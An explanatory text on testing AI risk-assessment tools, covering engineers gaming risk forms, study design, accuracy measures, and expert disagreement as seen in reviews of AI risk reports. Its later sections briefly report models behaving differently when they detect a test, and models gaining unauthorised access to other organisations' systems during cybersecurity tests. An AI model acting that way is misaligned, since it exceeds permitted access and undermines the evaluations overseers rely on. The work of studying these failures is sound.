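A tool can log every answer, every change and the reasons for them. Anyone who reads the log will see when an engineer changed "likely" to "unlikely" as soon as the form returned "high". Storing old answers takes almost no effort, but if writing reasons takes two minutes for each of twenty questions, it adds 40 minutes to a release, or nearly seven hours a year for a team with ten releases. Asking for reasons only when an answer lowers the rating would reduce this time.

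A log won't expose somebody who lies consistently from the start, or who misunderstands a question and gives a plausible reason. It could also discourage engineers from experimenting with their designs. A practice mode that records nothing would avoid this problem but let people rehearse the answers that produce a "low" rating. It would be safer to let engineers experiment freely on a copy of the assessment and require them to link any improved answer to an actual change in the product.

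Independent spot checks can catch both errors and gaming, provided that the checker examines the system and not just the form. In the earlier example, developers no longer gain from under-rating once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. If a check uncovers 80% of false ratings, checkers have to examine more than one system in eight to exceed that threshold. For 200 systems at 5,000 euros per check, this costs at least 125,000 euros.

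Checkers can spend their money better by concentrating on low ratings, claimed exceptions and claims that the rules don't apply, because few people gain from an undeserved "high". They should still pick some systems at random so that nobody can predict which ones will escape inspection. When a question concerns an observable fact, software can do part of the checking. The analysis of 1,759 iPhone apps, for instance, used their code and network traffic instead of what developers had written.

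A rater from another team isn't under pressure to meet the release date, so they would catch answers that the deadline had influenced, along with some of the engineer's misreadings. But they would need time to learn how the product works, and would miss anything the engineer left out of her description. Raters are also less independent when the company chooses them, as employers do when they commission an audit under the New York law. It would take less work to give the separate rater only the questions that require judgement, such as likelihood and severity, and leave the factual ones to the engineer.

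Locked scoring rules prevent a team from editing the tables that turn its answers into a rating. They take little effort to set up but prevent little manipulation, because changing an answer is easier than changing a table. They can also block useful changes, since different types of system may need different tables. A company could let one person outside the product teams approve changes and apply each change to all similar products. Recalculating old ratings with the new table would show whether the change had mainly helped the team that asked for it.

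A company can also reduce the cost of rating a system honestly. Herley's advice to security experts who wanted users to behave differently was to "offer a better tradeoff". If the main burden of a "high" rating is a three-week wait for a reviewer, hiring a second reviewer may encourage honesty more than another warning would. In the earlier example, under-rating would no longer save money on average if the cost of a "high" rating fell from 100,000 euros to below 50,000, even if the chance of detection stayed at 5%.

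## How to test an AI safety assessment tool

To find out whether an AI risk form works, a company has to give it to engineers, compare their ratings with specialists' ratings, and see what the engineers do next. The studies of LightSC, the AI Act decision tree and RiskLens left out the comparison, so they mostly showed that people could finish the task and found the tool helpful. The comparison requires a few dozen engineers, about ten written cases, and some specialists willing to give definite ratings.

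### From the decision to the follow-up

The tester should first write down which decision the tool supports. For the company that sells CV-sorting software, this might be whether to release a product immediately or wait for a specialist. If products rated "low" and "medium" can both go ahead, confusing those two levels does little harm, and the study can focus on the line between "medium" and "high".

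Next, the tester writes the cases. Each should be a short file about a fictional or disguised product, with a description, some test results and a page from the sales brochure. The file should state the important facts in different words from the form's. If the form asks about "vulnerable groups" and the file uses the same phrase, an engineer can match the words without understanding them.

Some test cases should be easy, to reveal who has misunderstood the tool altogether. Several should be near the threshold, because tools that all work on the easy cases may still differ there. Pairs of cases that differ in a single fact also help. For example, one program could copy CVs into a standard table, while the other does the same and also scores the applicants. If an engineer gives both the same rating, either the engineer has missed the difference or the tool doesn't include a question about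 it.

Written cases are easier to assess than real products because someone has already decided which facts to include. The tester can therefore add one case in which participants rate their own product and a specialist separately examines and rates the same product.

Specialists should set the reference ratings before the study starts. They should work alone at first, read the same files as the participants, and write down their reasons. A specialist who relies on outside knowledge of a product may mark participants wrong for missing a fact they weren't given. The specialists also shouldn't use the tool under test, because its flaws could end up in the reference ratings.

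After recruiting the engineers, the tester assigns them to versions of the tool at random. One group should get the company's current form, or just the case files and a blank page. The RiskLens study had no such group. Each engineer should use only one version, since practice with one would help with the next. Pasting a form into a chatbot is a different task from reading it, so if engineers are allowed to use AI assistants at work, they should have them in the study too, and the tester should record how they use them.

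The tester should also decide in advance which measure will determine whether the tool works. With six independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

A few months later, the same engineers should rate some of the old cases again, mixed with new ones, because CVSS raters changed many of their answers over nine months. By then some of the engineers will also have used the tool on real releases, and a specialist can examine a sample of those releases.

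### Six measures

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to question vague descriptions that mix a broad concern such as "effectiveness" with a particular way of counting. It also points out that a popular metric isn't necessarily a valid one. The effectiveness of an assessment tool could mean at least six things:

| Measure | Definition | How to collect it |
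|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Share of participants who can correctly explain the rating | Hide the result page, then ask what could cause harm, who could suffer and how the rating could be wrong |
| Accuracy by type of error | Share of high-risk cases rated too low (misses), and share of other cases rated high (false alarms) | Compare answers with the reference ratings |
| Agreement | How often two participants give the same case the same rating, with kappa to correct for chance | Have everyone rate the same cases |
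| Confidence against correctness | Average stated confidence minus the share of correct ratings | After each case, ask how likely the rating is to be right |
| Action taken | Share of cases in which the participant takes the right next step | Let participants release the product, change it or refer it to a specialist |
| Time | Median minutes for a first rating, and for an update after a small change | Log the start and finish |

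The comprehension questions are based on the three that Felt and colleagues asked about browser warnings. Participants should answer from memory, because people can dismiss a message without taking in any of it. In a 2006 laboratory study by Dhamija and colleagues, summarised by Akhawe and Felt, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. Only one participant could later describe its contents to the researchers, even though the task was to distinguish real websites from fraudulent ones.

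An engineer whose confidence averages 90% across ten ratings, but who gets seven right, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Testers can also check whether she was less confident in the three she got wrong. If so, a rule that sends every uncertain rating to a specialist would catch many of her mistakes, but it would catch none if she was equally sure of all ten.

A developer's risk rating may not match what they do about the product. One engineer may correctly rate a hiring product "high" risk and release it anyway, while another rates it "medium" but asks a specialist to look at it because something bothers her. Job applicants are better off with the second engineer, even though her rating was wrong.

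Satisfaction questionnaires can't replace any of these measures, because people who misread a question usually don't know it. Engineers with a deadline would probably also give excellent reviews to a two-minute form that rated every product "low". Questionnaires can help find confusing pages and predict whether people will use a voluntary tool, but they can't measure how many dangerous products the tool would let through.

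### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose 40 engineers use Tool A and another 40 use Tool B. All of them rate the same 10 cases, 4 of which are high-risk according to the reference ratings. Each group makes 160 judgements about high-risk cases and 240 about the others:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk judgements caught | 120 of 160 (75%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| High-risk judgements missed | 40 | 64 |
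| False alarms | 36 of 240 (15%) | 12 of 240 (5%) |
| Correct overall | 324 of 400 (81%) | 324 of 400 (81%) |

The two tools have the same overall accuracy, but Tool B misses 24 more high-risk judgements than Tool A and raises 24 fewer false alarms. A report that gave only the overall accuracy would hide this difference. Engineers might well prefer Tool B because it bothers them less.

Which tool is better depends on the cost of each error, and on how common high-risk products are. The study used 40% high-risk cases in order to get enough data on misses. If only 5% of a company's products are high-risk and the error rates stay the same, 2,000 products would give these results:

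| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk products caught | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| High-risk products missed | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms | 285 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Correct overall | 84.5% | 93.3% |

Tool B now looks much more accurate, although it still misses more of the high-risk products. Tool A catches 15 more of them but raises 190 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra product caught. If each false alarm takes up a day of a specialist's time, Tool A is worth having as long as missing a high-risk product does more damage than losing 13 of those days. That is probably true for software that screens thousands of job applicants.

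This calculation ignores how false alarms affect the way engineers respond to later ratings. About 79% of Tool A's "high" ratings would be wrong, compared with 61% of Tool B's, so engineers could come to distrust either tool. They would have little reason to do so in a study where 40% of the cases are high-risk, because a smaller share of the "high" ratings would be wrong.

The difference in catch rates, 15 percentage points, could also be partly luck. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

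1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 160 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 160) ≈ 10 points

so the true difference would probably lie between 5 and 25 points. But one engineer's answers aren't independent. If she believes that a product is safe whenever a person makes the final decision, she may miss all four high-risk cases for the same reason. The usual correction multiplies the margin by the square root of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

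where m is the number of high-risk cases per engineer (here 4) and ρ measures how strongly one person's answers go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ρ at 0.3, the margin grows to 14 points, and the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 29. With ρ at 0.5, the margin is 16 points, and the two tools could be equally good at catching high-risk cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 points with ρ at 0.3, the tester would need about 71 engineers per tool instead of 40.

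With only four high-risk cases, a single case could also produce the difference between the tools. If 35 of Tool A's users and 11 of Tool B's rated one case high, that case alone would account for the entire difference of 24. Tool A might just have one well-worded question that fits that case. Testing more cases would help with this problem, but recruiting more engineers wouldn't. The analysis should allow for differences between cases as well as between people, which standard statistical software can do with a mixed-effects model.

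Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Role-playing and the laboratory

People may behave differently in a study than at work. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which Schechter and colleagues had 57 people log in to a bank's website, where a certificate warning appeared. Some participants used their own passwords, while others played a role and typed fake ones. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning. Only 36% of those using their own passwords did, so the rate among role-players must have been higher than 53%. The difference was statistically significant.

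Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated Sunshine's laboratory study of certificate warnings with more representative participants. On a bank's website, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users clicked through the warning. More than 40% of the participants said the laboratory had influenced them to do so, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. The researchers concluded that the setting had biased their results. Akhawe and Felt's field data support this conclusion, since Firefox users at home clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings. The comparison isn't exact, because the field data came from a slightly different version of the warning and covered all kinds of websites.

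Both studies suggest that people look more careless in the laboratory than they are. A laboratory test of an AI risk form could be biased in either direction. An engineer who rates imaginary hiring software has no real applicants to worry about, so she may rush. But she also has no release date or impatient manager, and she knows somebody will examine her answers, so she may take more care than she would at work.

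A tester can make the study more realistic by using files from the company's past products, setting a time limit, and not announcing that the study is about safety. Naiakshina and colleagues hired freelancers for what looked like an ordinary programming job and told them about the research only afterwards. A company could truthfully describe its study as a trial of the release process and explain the details at the end.

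Akhawe and Felt collected data from browsers in ordinary use, and a company can collect data from its form in the same way. The log will show how long engineers take, where they stop and which answers they change. Unlike the laboratory study, it can't show whether the ratings are right, because nobody has set reference ratings for the company's real products. Specialists would have to rate a random sample of those products, including ones that engineers rated "low", because products rated "high" can't reveal cases where engineers missed a high risk.

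### Students, freelancers and professionals

Working engineers are expensive and hard to recruit. If they responded as rarely as the Python programmers in Gorski's cryptography experiment, recruiting 80 would take about 58,000 emails, though offering payment would help.

Students are a reasonable substitute for professional developers for some purposes. Naiakshina and colleagues also gave their password task to developers employed by German companies, who did better than the students and freelancers. But in all three groups, people who were told to store the passwords securely did so more often than people who weren't. This suggests that students can show which of two versions works better, but are less reliable for estimating how many mistakes professionals will make. The result comes from a single programming task, and filling in a risk form depends more on knowing how customers use a product,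 which students have had little chance to learn.

Experience doesn't guarantee a more accurate rating. In the CVSS experiment by Allodi and colleagues, professionals were more accurate than security students on only one of seven metrics. A sensible plan is to use students to find confusing questions and compare early drafts, then test the final version with engineers who have shipped AI products. Freelancers can show whether the tool makes sense to people outside the company, but they lack the colleagues an employee would ask about a difficult question.

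Volunteers are also more likely to care about responsible AI. A company can reduce this problem by picking engineers at random from its teams and giving them work time for the study. The engineers should know that their managers won't see individual results, or they may give the answers they think their managers want.

### A condition in which "low" pays

In most studies, participants gain nothing by choosing one rating over another, but an engineer with a deadline benefits from a "low" rating. A tester can recreate this incentive by making "high" ratings lead to extra work. All users get the same fixed fee and the same instruction to rate the cases honestly. Half the users of each tool leave at a fixed time, while the other half must fill in a 20-minute mitigation plan for each "high" rating before they can leave. Extra work is a better incentive than a cash bonus because a "high" rating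 usually means extra work for an engineer.

Suppose that with the fixed departure time Tool A's users miss 25% of high-risk judgements and Tool B's miss 40%, as before. When a "high" rating means extra work, Tool A's miss rate rises to 41% and Tool B's to 42%. The gap may shrink because Tool A's users estimate how likely harm is, and can shade that estimate downwards, while Tool B's users report whether a test has found any harm. Without the second condition, the company would have chosen Tool A for an advantage that almost disappears when users face a deadline.

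The tester should analyze borderline cases separately, since those answers are the easiest to skew. The log should also show who lowered an answer after the form returned "high". If the miss rate rises but few developers go back to change answers, developers have probably learned which answers lead to the extra work and are avoiding them from the start.

Twenty minutes is a small burden compared with a missed release date, so a tool that resists manipulation in the experiment may still fail at work. Some participants may also treat the condition as a game the researchers invited them to play. The experiment is therefore better at showing that a tool is easy to manipulate than at showing that it is safe from manipulation.

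### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these measures of accuracy depend on the reference ratings, and even specialists often disagree about AI safety. One example is the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

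METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If this were a case in a study, both Anthropic and METR would consider "low" the correct answer. An engineer who chose "low" because she trusted the safeguards would get full marks, though METR would reject her reasoning. The reason matters because the next model may be more capable, and a low rating based on limited capabilities would then no longer hold. Reference ratings should therefore include the experts' reasons and confidence, and the study should ask participants for both.

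METR's conclusions also depended on the information it had. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone designing a study therefore has to decide whether experts should base the reference rating on the file alone or on everything they know. Using only the file is fair to participants, but using everything the experts know gets closer to the truth. The tester could collect both ratings to see how much the file leaves out.

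More information doesn't always settle a disagreement. In November, METR published two documents about the use of AI to automate AI research, for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. People who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

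### Why benchmark scores can't settle it

Automated safety tests look like a way round the experts, because they produce a number without anyone's opinion. But somebody had to decide what the test should count as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took apart five popular benchmarks, all based on the usage policies of major AI providers. Each consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI model with instructions for judging the responses. The researchers collected responses from 13 openly available models and had all five scorers judge every response. For the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the results were:

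| Scorer | Responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The scorers judged identical responses, so the models' behaviour can't explain the gap. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. Across the experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because they had only 13 models.

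The choice of benchmark had the least effect on models at the top and bottom of the ranking. One version of Google's Gemma was always among the three safest, but a model adapted for finance spanned nine of the 13 places, depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. This limits the use of benchmarks as an answer key, because a study most needs a reliable one for models in the middle of the ranking. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy or hate, where context matters more. Newer scorers might agree better on clear cases, but people would still have to decide how much detail makes an answer harmful.

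Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in a larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked the models in the same order. For safety benchmarks, the correlations were often weak. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more closely related to reasoning test scores than to other measures of bias. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark when they release a model, so an engineer who relies on it to judge whether hiring software is fair may mostly be learning how well the model reasons. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation doesn't prove either benchmark wrong, since two tests can define the same word in different but valid ways.

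Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. They give "harmlessness" as an example. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations, or societal standards. Good scores can also mislead because some models behave differently when they detect a test. METR (2026) raised this weakness in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own report.

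Testers of assessment tools can borrow Khan and Hadfield-Menell's method. An assessment tool has two parts, its questions and the formula that turns answers into a rating. If two tools' questions cover the same facts, the tester can run one set of engineers' answers through both formulas. Any difference between the ratings then comes from the formulas. If both formulas give the same wrong rating, the engineers probably misunderstood a question.

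### Panels, recorded disagreement and later incidents

Most studies use an expert panel. Several specialists rate each case independently, discuss their differences and settle on one answer. This is quick and gives the tester a definite answer to score the tool against.

A panel's members can share blind spots, especially if they work together. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that claim. Even a panel of 16 doesn't provide 16 independent opinions when its members are colleagues who see the same evidence and talk every day. For the CV software, a panel should include people from several employers and someone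 who knows how applicants with career gaps fare.

A single agreed answer also hides how close the vote was. In the worked example, 35 of Tool A's users and 11 of Tool B's rated one case high. Suppose a panel of five experts had rated that case high-risk by three votes to two. If one of the three had voted the other way, the case would not have counted as high-risk. Each tool would then have caught 85 of 120 high-risk judgements, and Tool A would have raised 71 false alarms to Tool B's 23. A company willing to accept false alarms in return for fewer misses would have chosen Tool A under the original vote, but Tool B after one expert changed their mind.

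When experts disagree about a case, the tester can record the disagreement and score each answer by the share of experts who chose it. If three of five experts say "high" and two say "medium", an engineer gets 0.6 of a point for "high", 0.4 for "medium" and nothing for "low". Disagreement is normal even on easier questions than AI risk. When pairs of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers answered the same questions about 46 published papers, their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52.

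But vote counts give an uninformed opinion as much weight as a good one, and a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the split. With three votes out of five, the true share of experts who would say "high" could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The company also has to turn the split into a single decision to release the product or hold it back.

Later incidents seem like the most objective reference because they show what a product did, but they are rare and can take a long time to find. In its March 2026 review, METR based its confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.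 In August, the company found a fourth incident in records the search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

This incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote in March. But it shows that an incident can stay hidden for seven months at a company with detailed records and a strong reason to search them. An employer that rejects applicants unfairly may keep no record that would reveal the unfairness.

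A lack of incidents is weak evidence that the tool's ratings are correct when there are few products. If 200 products rated "low" run for a year without causing any known harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.5% a year (roughly 3 divided by 200). A correct "high" rating can also look like a false alarm later if the company added safeguards that prevented the harm. Incidents are most useful for finding products the tool rated too low. When a product rated "low" harms someone, the company should add it to the cases for the next study.

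The tester can treat the panel's answer as the correct answer where at least four of five experts agree, and report accuracy only for those cases. Where the experts are split, the tester shouldn't mark any rating wrong, but there may still be a right action. If specialists with plenty of time can't agree whether hiring software is high-risk, the engineer using the tool shouldn't decide alone, so the study can count how often each tool leads her to refer the case.

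Some risks may have hardly any test cases with an agreed answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the danger that more capable AI systems will work against human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If a tool asks engineers to rate this risk, testers can check whether the engineers understand the tool, agree with one another and make sensible referrals. However, an accuracy figure would only measure how closely the engineers match the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key.
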